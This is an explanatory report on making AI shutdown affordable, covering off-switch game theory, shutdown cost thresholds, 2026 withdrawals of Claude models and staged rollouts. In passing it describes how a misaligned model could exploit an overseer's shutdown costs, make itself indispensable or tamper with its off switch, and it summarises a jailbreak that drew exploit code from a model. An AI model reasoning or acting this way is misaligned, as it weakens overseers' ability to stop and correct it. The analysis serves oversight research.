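# Keeping AI Shutdown Affordable: Fallbacks, Rollback and Redundancy

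## Why a costly shutdown is hard to threaten

Shutting down an AI model means withdrawing it from use after deployment, temporarily or permanently. The overseer is the person or body that can order a shutdown, such as a company's risk committee or a regulator. To stop a model that runs on known hardware, an engineer usually only has to revoke its permissions or disconnect its servers.

Once a firm routes its claims or payments through a model, stopping the model stops that work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on keeping business services going through disruptions, classifies AI components by whether the firm has a viable fallback, meaning something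 that can do the work while the model is off. A component is "degradable" if staff working by hand or software with fixed rules could keep the service going, perhaps in a reduced form, and the disruption would stay within what the firm can tolerate. It is "irreducible" if the firm has no viable fallback, in which case the service stops when the component does.

An overseer in that position can still announce that it will switch the model off at the first sign of danger, but nobody has much reason to believe the threat.

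### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would allow this. In the game, an AI is considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait, so that the human chooses between U and 0. The AI's goal is to maximise the human's payoff. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 4 on average, and waiting yields 9, because the human blocks the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human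 is rational, waiting is never worse than the AI's other options, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be positive or negative. The game assumes that the human loses nothing by switching the AI off, since this yields 0 whoever does it and however much anyone has come to rely on the AI.

Later papers changed other parts of the game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lowers the payoff when the robot takes up the human's attention. A household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug is safe but nearly useless, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies what happens when the human's messages to the AI are costly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for a human who errs in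 arbitrary ways, but keeps the payoff of shutdown at zero. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows, and shows that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human should then sometimes go ahead without asking. Its model allows shutdown a nonzero payoff, but the paper focuses on who knows what. By contrast, an overseer whose business runs on the model has to worry about the expense of stopping it.

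The original game can be extended so that switching the AI off causes a loss of C, whoever does it. Waiting then yields the better of U and −C, and the proof holds as before, so an AI that shares the human's aims still has no reason to bypass the switch. But a rational human will now allow any action that does less than C of damage. This is sensible when the AI shares the human's aims, since it then proposes harmful actions only by mistake, but much riskier when the AI has aims of its own and can work out how much damage the human will tolerate.

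### The shutdown threshold

Here, a model is misaligned if it pursues aims its overseer would reject, and sound otherwise. The probability that the model is misaligned, given what the overseer knows, is p. The shutdown cost, C, is everything the overseer loses by switching the model off, including losses from the move to a substitute and from the restart. The avoided harm, H, is the expected loss from leaving a misaligned model running.

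Switching off costs C whether the model is misaligned or not. Leaving it on costs nothing if the model is sound and H if it is misaligned, so on average it costs p × H. The overseer therefore does better to switch off only if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the shutdown threshold.

Meteorologists have used this rule since the early twentieth century, as the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives it for someone who can pay a fixed cost to guard against bad weather, and lists cost-loss ratios that other researchers estimated for real decisions: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit the roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%. Richardson notes that the rule simplifies by assuming that every consequence can be expressed as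 a number and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average. If a loss of H would bankrupt an overseer, they should probably switch off well before p reaches C/H.

Suppose an insurer uses a single model to handle its 10,000 claims a day, and leaving a misaligned model in that job would cost the insurer $500 million in expectation (H = $500m). Switching the model off costs $40m if the insurer has prepared nothing and $5m if it has a good fallback ready. Its threshold is therefore 40/500, or 8%, without preparation and 5/500, or 1%, with the fallback.

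Now suppose an alarm (evidence that the model may be misaligned) raises p to 5%. The expected harm of leaving the model on is then $25m (5% of $500m). Shutting it down would cost the unprepared insurer $40m, so it leaves the model on and is $15m better off on average. The prepared insurer shuts the model down for $5m and is $20m better off on average.

| Suspicion (p) | Expected harm if left on | Overseer with C = $40m | Overseer with C = $5m |
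|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5m | leaves it on | leaves it on |
| 5% | $25m | leaves it on | switches it off |
| 10% | $50m | switches it off | switches it off |

The two overseers have the same model, the same evidence and the same opinion of the danger. Because a shutdown would cost the unprepared overseer $40m, it is right to leave the model on at a 5% risk. If it made a mistake, it did so earlier, by letting the cost get that high.

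A model's own conduct can also raise the cost of shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider an AI that always obeys a shutdown order and a human who always gives the order when shutdown is the better option. Even this AI can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because keeping it then becomes the better option. Carey and Everitt therefore add a separate requirement, which they call caution, that the human must be able to shut the AI down at any time without ending up worse off than under some neutral baseline. At the fictional insurer, every $5m that the model's conduct adds to the shutdown cost raises the threshold by one percentage point.

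### What people expect after the flood

Suppose a government announces that anyone who builds on a flood plain will get no relief. People build there anyway, and when the river floods, the government pays to help the families who have lost their homes. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses this example to show why people learn to ignore such announcements and watch what governments do. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had used flood control as one of their examples in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977). They argued more generally that a policymaker who picks the best available option at every moment can still end up with a worse result overall, because those choices don't account for how people adapt to a policymaker who chooses that way.

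Three terms from this literature also apply to shutdown. "Ex post" means at the moment of decision, which comes after the houses have flooded for the government, and after the alarm for an overseer whose organisation already depends on the model. A credible threat is one that the overseer would still want to carry out ex post. The government's threat to withhold relief is not credible. A commitment is a promise, rule or mechanism, fixed in advance, that makes the overseer act even if the overseer would prefer not to ex post. A law against relief payments would be a commitment if the legislature could not simply repeal it after the next flood.

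Suppose the unprepared insurer's board declares, before the model goes live, that it will switch the model off at any suspicion above 1%. Even if the board is sincere, keeping its word at 5% would leave the insurer $15m worse off than breaking it, and anyone who can estimate C and H can see that in advance. People would believe the same declaration from the prepared insurer, but it hardly needs to make one, since it would switch the model off at 5% anyway.

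Game theorists faced the same difficulty in their own definitions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. It can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out, as long as the occasion never arises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) recounts how Schelling's work on credible commitments led Reinhard Selten to a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Many equilibria that rest on empty threats fail this test. Schelling, who was writing about nuclear deterrence, also observed that a threat is easier to make credible the less its maker expects to lose by carrying it out, and this applies directly to the insurer.

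### Why an empty threat does no work

Unlike ordinary machinery, an AI system may be able to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of shutdown. Such a system can presumably also judge whether anyone will use the mechanism, so it makes sense to talk of threatening it with shutdown.

Suppose a misaligned model values the gain from some misconduct at g and the loss from being taken out of service at L. If the overseer responds to the misconduct by shutting the model down with probability q, the model does better to behave when q × L is larger than g. When q is zero, any gain makes misconduct worthwhile, whatever the overseer has announced. At the unprepared insurer, q is zero for all misconduct that leaves suspicion below 8%, so a model that knew this could misbehave up to that limit. At the prepared insurer, the limit would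 be 1%.

An overseer would also like its threat to help it tell a misaligned model from a sound one. An empty threat does not help here either. Suppose the overseer watches whether the model tampers with its off switch. If the model expects that nobody will press the switch, it has nothing to gain by tampering, misaligned or not. Both kinds leave the switch alone, and a suspicion of 5% stays at 5%. Suppose instead that the threat is real, that a sound model never tampers, and that a misaligned one tries to half the time. An attempt now settles the matter, and the absence of one lowers the suspicion from 5% to about 2.6%. (That a real threat provokes tampering is also a danger, if the tampering might work.)

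Detecting misaligned models and deterring them compete to some extent, because a misaligned model that the threat of shutdown has fully deterred looks just like an aligned one. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper on delegating decisions to an AI of unknown alignment, reports a result by Chen and colleagues (2024) that draws on both. If the AI has imperfect recall and the overseer can run enough tests, some misaligned AIs eventually give themselves away, others behave well to avoid detection, and the overseer does as well as possible. But a misaligned AI has reason to avoid detection only if being detected has consequences.

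Researchers dispute how far existing models reason like this. *The Law of Stop* sets out the usual argument that staying in operation is useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counters that both the informal and the formal versions of this argument need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of existential catastrophe. If the sceptics are right, deterrence is a much weaker reason to make the threat of shutdown credible. The threshold rule applies either way. At a suspicion of 5%, the unprepared insurer leaves the model running and bears the risk, even if the model has never formed any expectation about its overseer.

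### Binding the overseer, or lowering the cost

Better engineering of the model does not ensure that the overseer will follow through on a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* discusses a proposal under which an AI would shut itself down once it became capable enough to escape its containment. The proposal works only if the developers then stop building stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee.

One remedy is for the overseer to bind itself to act. The Royal Swedish Academy's account of Schelling gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. It adds that such commitments work only if they are irreversible or very costly to undo. If the unprepared insurer bound itself to switch off above 1%, breaking that rule would save it $15m on average at a suspicion of 5%, and nearly $35m just above 1%. A rule strong enough to hold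 despite those savings would also force shutdowns when the model is sound. If the 5% estimate is accurate, 19 out of 20 shutdowns at that level would be false alarms, costing $40m each.

The other remedy is to make a shutdown less expensive, so that the overseer will want to switch the model off when suspicion arises and doesn't need to promise it in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki mention independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to reduce the cost of interruption. A false alarm then costs the fictional insurer $5m instead of $40m. The insurer has to pay for the preparations even in years without an alarm, and it will still leave the model on if its suspicion is below 1%.

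## Estimating what a shutdown would cost

The fictional insurer knows that a shutdown would cost $40m without preparation and $5m with it. A real overseer has to estimate its own costs, and should do so before any alarm, because afterwards there is little time and the people who supply the numbers may already be arguing for or against a shutdown.

### Listing what depends on the model

The estimate starts with a list of every process that calls the model. Business-continuity planners call this kind of exercise a business impact analysis. The company's own programs are easy to trace because server logs and bills show which of them send requests to the model. Staff who use it through a chat window and suppliers whose products contain it are harder to trace. When the US Department of Defense set out to remove Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, it ordered its contractors to find out and report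 how much they relied on Anthropic's products, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times.

Some processes need the model to run, and others need it only when somebody wants to change them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, measured this difference among traders on public blockchains, where anyone can see when a new trading program is released and what the programs already running trade. Wu compared these records with a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program on Ethereum fell by about a third. It was down by about a third again two days later and rebounded on the third day. The programs already running traded as usual, because they have to act within milliseconds and can't wait several seconds for a language model to answer.

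The insurer's claims service would stop if the model were shut down. A pricing program that its engineers wrote with the model's help would keep running, and the insurer could probably delay changes to it for weeks.

The overseer then sets the longest tolerable outage for each process on the list. Losses often grow faster than the outage. Paying a claim a day late annoys the customer, while paying it a month late may break a legal deadline. If no substitute could take over within the tolerable outage, the overseer should prepare one for that process first, or at least know that the process cannot be stopped safely.

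The remaining work is to put a price on six items:

- lost service: revenue, penalties and harm to customers while the work is stopped or running at reduced capacity
- the move to a substitute: contracts, installation, testing, and any difference in running costs
- rebuilding the prompts, automated workflows and connections to other software that people made for the old model
- recertification, where a regulator, customer or security office has to approve the substitute before anyone may use it
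- retraining staff, including the mistakes they make while they learn how the substitute goes wrong
- restart: checking the original model, bringing it back and clearing the work that piled up

The time needed to recover after a restart is easy to underestimate. If the insurer received 10,000 claims a day and handled none for 20 days, it would have a backlog of 200,000. A service with 10% spare capacity could clear only 1,000 of these a day on top of new claims, so customers would face delays for another 200 days.

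C should exclude money already spent on preparation, because by the time of the alarm that money is gone whether or not the overseer switches the AI off. That spending does matter earlier, when the overseer decides whether to prepare. For work that is postponed, C should include only the harm caused by the delay. In Wu's data, for example, the rebound on the third day suggests that the traders released at least some of the missing programs late.

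### The insurer's two figures

The unprepared insurer needs 20 days to find, test and approve a substitute, and loses $2m a day in that time, or $200 for each claim that would normally arrive. This covers everything on the list, including the pay of the people building the replacement and the cost of clearing the backlog. The prepared insurer needs two days to restore full service. It loses only $1m a day because its fallback handles some of the claims from the start, but it spends another $3m on switching over and back.

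| Fictional insurer | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Days until full service | 20 | 2 |
| Loss per day | $2m | $1m |
| Loss over the outage | $40m | $2m |
| Separate cost of switching | none (included in the daily loss) | $3m |
| Shutdown cost (C) | $40m | $5m |
| Shutdown threshold, with H = $500m | 8% | 1% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the outage. Cutting it from 20 days to two saves $36m at the unprepared insurer's daily loss. Halving the daily loss saves only $2m more, and the switching cost reduces the total savings by $3m.

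An error in forecasting the length of an outage can change the decision to shut down. Each day of outage adds $2m to the unprepared insurer's cost and 0.4 percentage points to its threshold. At a suspicion of 5%, where the expected harm is $25m, a shutdown is worthwhile only if the outage would last less than 12.5 days. If the insurer's managers expect 20 days but the outage would last only 10, they leave the model running when they should switch it off, because the real cost is $20m and the real threshold is 4%.

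In 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude models twice. One withdrawal took hours and the other took about seven months.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

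According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. This export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same, but it complied.

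The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Likewise, any overseer that can only switch off a whole model has to stop every use, even when only some uses look dangerous. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the exact time of the switch-off. FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended*, a page on a course website and a weak source, puts it at around 00:50 UTC on 13 June, about three and a half hours after the order.

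The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. It had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Users therefore got back a model that refused more of their ordinary work.

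Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption. It had left its other models running, including Opus 4.8, the strongest of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* lists Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so customers who fell back on the older model paid half as much for the same amount of text. Some may have had to adjust their programs, because the two models behave differently when called from other software. For example, Fable 5 has only one mode of reasoning.

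*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of what customers lost. Hua followed 297 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Developers propose a change to a project by opening a "pull request", and someone with control of the project accepts the change by merging it. Claude's coding tool can label the changes it helps write with the model's name, so Hua could see which model each developer was using.

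While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The developers kept working at about the same pace, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. Hua also compared the share of their pull requests merged within seven days with the share for 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may well have been zero.

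These figures would miss some losses. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the change also merged it 95% of the time, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 existed, so a better model could not raise the rate much. A developer who had to spend longer checking the older model's code, or who put off a hard problem until July, could look just as productive. Hua's study also covers only Fable 5. The security teams using Mythos 5 may have lost more, because they had chosen it for work that the safeguards on other models tend to block.

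Even so, if the suspension had badly disrupted these developers' work, they would probably have opened fewer pull requests. Many were also slow to return to Fable 5. In the first two weeks of July, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it. Price may be part of the reason, since from 8 July subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with separate credits.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks since late 2024, and for most of that time was the only large language model publicly known to be there. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Bloomberg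 Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors (1)* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure military networks, told the reporters of Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is simple to take one model out and install another. The article's headline figure for this step is minutes. Most of the work lay in the other items on the list:

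- The Pentagon had built a great deal around Claude. Palantir's Maven system, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps to choose targets, used prompts and workflows that people had made with Anthropic's coding tool. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose the agents they had created to search through large amounts of data.
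- Any substitute needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one.
- Staff had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to over-trust machines, worried that they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.
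- Some service was lost at once. One official said that staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches that Claude had done.

Within hours of the formal blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, but the deal did not give the department a working substitute. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in early June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

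Some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows on Claude. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and phasing out Anthropic's tools in a way they could reverse. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The families on the flood plain also bet that the government would back down. Staff who think a shutdown order will not last have good reason to delay, and the overseer should allow for this when it estimates how long a withdrawal would take.

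The department missed its deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes Michael as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". The department confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

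The BBC's sources gave a different account. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary of the BBC's report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes Claude as deeply built into the military's main intelligence and data system, where it sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped identify possible targets. Several sources told the BBC that Claude was still doing such work in early October, including for operations against Iran. That system sounds like Maven. If it was, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong, unless Michael counted Maven as switched while parts of it still ran on Claude. Alternatively, the work may have gone on in another system.

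The two sides also disagree about how much the change hurt. A former defence official told the BBC that tools like this are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful. Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, Clubic, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations. Michael had led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar's company sells Maven to the Pentagon, so both had an interest in the switch looking painless. Many of the people who told Reuters that it would be slow and costly had been happy with Claude and did not want to lose it. An overseer that asks its own staff for an estimate will also hear from people with a stake in the answer,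 and should ask both sides to show how they reached their numbers.

The withdrawal took a little over seven months from Hegseth's order, much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders forecast. This may be because the department mostly put new models into systems it had already certified, whereas Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system. The department may also have rushed the approvals. Saunders knew the field, but the forecast was still around twice the actual time, and an error that large would have changed the unprepared insurer's decision at a suspicion of 5%.

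### Why one withdrawal took hours and the other months

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | three days | more than a year |
| Built around the model | very little | prompts, workflows and agents, in Maven and elsewhere |
| Substitute ready for use | Opus 4.8, already available to the same customers | none publicly known on the classified networks |
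| Time from order to end of use | probably a few hours | about seven months |
| Reason for the order | a jailbreak | a dispute over terms of use |

Fable 5's customers had not had time to become dependent on it. Most of what they had built before 9 June ran on older models, and they could return to those models without needing approval. The Pentagon, by contrast, had spent more than a year fitting its work to a single model. Michael later said relying on one model was a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, and that the department's first priority was now to have several.

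Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the deployment's age, its depth of integration or the lack of an approved substitute. These factors also tend to occur together, because people build more around a model the longer they have it. Kahn described Claude's role at the Pentagon as closer to a chatbot's than to an autonomous agent's. If removing a model used this way took seven months, an organisation whose agents carry out whole processes might need longer.

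The two overseers also differed in how much they stood to lose. In June, the government ordered the shutdown and left Anthropic and its customers to bear most of the losses. The Pentagon wanted Claude gone but would itself lose the use of it, and it gave itself six months and then overran. Under the threshold rule, we would expect a dependent overseer to behave this way. But the Pentagon also had less reason to hurry, since it was not claiming that Claude was about to do something dangerous.

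The government withdrew Fable 5 in June because it worried that people could get round the model's safeguards, and the Pentagon withdrew Claude because it objected to Anthropic's conditions on its use. Both withdrawals would have been harder if the government had instead suspected misalignment. Customers could not have assumed that their fallback, Opus 4.8, was safe, because the same company trained both it and Fable 5, and whatever went wrong in training one might have gone wrong in training the other. The Pentagon avoided most of the lost service by keeping Claude running during an orderly seven-month migration to its replacements. If it had needed to switch Claude off at once, some of the work would have had to stop for months or go back to people with spreadsheets, which would have been more disruptive than the migration.

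### What earlier bans and outages did to output

Before 2026, most of the evidence on the sudden withdrawal of AI tools came from Italy. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later. Several research groups used the ban to measure what people lose when this happens.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output on GitHub fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. That figure should no longer count as evidence, because Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more data and reached a very different conclusion. The new paper compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and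 Spain. Experienced Italian developers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they resolved slightly fewer routine issues. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two business days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared developers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal throughout the ban and for four weeks after it. Italian output, measured by new projects, code changes and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study missed this because it looked at only four days on either side of the ban. That can't be the full explanation, since the largest weekly fall estimated in *Beyond Code*, about 8%,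 came in the first week. The way the two studies measured output may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a developer did anything on a given day, so someone who made three changes instead of six would have looked just as productive.

Other researchers, from the business school at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, argued in a working paper that the ban had hurt Italian firms, based on the firms' share prices during the ban (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023). Share prices reflect what investors expected the ban to cost, which is useful to know but may be quite different from the work firms actually lost.

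None of these numbers can be used in an estimate today without adjustment. Italian developers could still use other chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and some got round the ban by disguising their location. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and suggested pieces of code, whereas current agents carry out entire tasks. Even the higher figure of 6.4% is therefore likely to be too low for an organisation that loses its only model now. That figure also comes from people who lost a tool and could work a little harder to compensate, whereas the insurer's claims service has no person in the process who could do so.

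Counts of output can also hide a fall in quality. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, dropped others and lowered their standards for reading and writing. One stopped polishing English emails, and another gave up organising information. An employer can't use the study to estimate how common such effects are, because the group was small, young and mostly students, and the researchers had picked people who depended on these tools.

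Its most useful finding for estimating C is that participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take without a model. They had not noticed how much faster it had made them. The insurer's claims staff may well make the same mistake if a manager asks how many claims they could handle by hand. It would be safer to time them on a few hundred real claims with the model switched off.

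## Releasing a model in stages

When the US government withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost little, partly because the model was three days old and their previous models were still running. A staged rollout extends this early period, when customers lose little if a model is withdrawn. The overseer releases the model to a growing share of users or tasks, checks its behaviour before each increase, and keeps the old system ready to resume the work.

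Software engineers already release ordinary programs this way. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company updates its services, calls the first small release a canary, after the birds that coal miners carried to detect gas. In its example, a new version of a web service fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail while they find the problem, instead of 20%. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services.

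### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after users had taught it to be racist and homophobic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, or about 6,000 an hour. Microsoft said some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness in the program. A review after the first 3,000 tweets would have come half an hour in, which may have been too early to catch the attack. But with a cap of a few thousand tweets a day, Tay would have posted far fewer offensive tweets before Microsoft shut it down.

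In November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. Its text sounded plausible but was sometimes false, and Meta took the demo down after three days of complaints, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team kept offering the models to researchers who asked for them. If Meta had started with those researchers, they could have found many of the errors before the public did.

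Microsoft and Meta could shut their models down quickly because hardly anyone's work depended on them. Suppose the fictional insurer moved all its claims to a new model on the first day and dismissed the people who had handled them. Like Microsoft and Meta, it would expose every customer to the model at once, but stopping would also cost it $40m.

### From internal use to full traffic

The insurer could start by letting its own staff try the model on closed claims, where a wrong answer harms nobody. It could then send the model copies of the day's real claims and compare its answers with the existing system's decisions, without acting on them. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that the copies can still affect the live service if the test and live systems share stored data. The insurer would have to make sure a copied claim could not trigger a second payment.

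Next, the model handles 1% of live claims, or 100 a day, while the existing system handles the rest. Software should pick the model's claims at random so that they resemble the others. Google advises against the simpler method of replacing the existing system entirely and comparing the results with last week's, because usage changes from day to day for reasons unrelated to the release. The insurer also needs separate error figures for each system. If the model handles 1% of claims and gets 20% of those wrong, it adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, which is too little to notice.

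If the model passes, its share rises in planned steps. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a page from the company's release-software business, lists the later steps as 10%, 50% and 100%. The first stage it describes usually lasts between a few hours and a day, and engineers use it to check only for drastic failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. They look for subtler faults in the later, larger samples.

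Throughout the rollout, the old system must remain able to take back all of the work. While the model handles 1% of claims, stopping it means returning 100 claims a day to a system that already handles 9,900. If each returned claim is delayed by a full day, at the insurer's usual loss of $200 per claim, C is $20,000. H also falls. If harm is proportional to the number of claims, leaving a misaligned model running at this stage would cost $5m in expectation instead of $500m. The threshold is then $20,000 divided by $5m, or 0.4%, compared with 8% for the unprepared insurer after a full release. At a suspicion of 5%, the expected harm is $250,000, far more than the $20,000 cost of stopping, so the insurer should stop the model.

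The smaller share shrinks C and H equally, so the threshold falls only if the old system can take over the model's claims. Suppose the insurer cut its old capacity each time it increased the model's share, and then had to stop the model at 50%. For 20 days, it would be unable to process the 5,000 claims a day that the model had been handling, which would cost $20m. With H at $250m, the threshold would be back at 8%. The insurer should therefore keep its full old capacity until the model has handled all the claims for some time. This is expensive. Google notes that keeping a second copy of a service on standby takes twice the resources.

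Some harms aren't proportional to traffic. A model that handles 1% of claims but can read every customer's file could leak all of them, and Google excludes data leaks from its exposure calculations. To limit that kind of harm, the insurer has to restrict what the model can access.

### How long each stage should last

Suppose a fault strikes a fraction f of claims at random. The chance that n claims go through without it is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to be 5% or less, so

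n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is approximately 3/f.

A fault that strikes one claim in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 claims to find.

| Fictional insurer: fault strikes one claim in | Claims needed | Time at 1% of claims | Time at 10% | Time at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
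| 500,000 | 1.5 million | 41 years | 4 years | 150 days |

Thirty days at 1% and three days at 10% give the same amount of evidence, and on average three customers suffer the fault either way. But the slower stage gives staff longer to notice and react before the next 3,000 claims go through.

These are minimum waits, since the formula assumes that somebody recognises the fault the first time it occurs. If reviewers catch only half of the faulty decisions, the insurer needs 6,000 claims. It needs many more if the old system also makes the same mistake. Suppose the old system makes it on one claim in 1,000 and the model makes it on two in 1,000. At the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need to put roughly 16,000 claims through the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10% of traffic, that takes more than two weeks.

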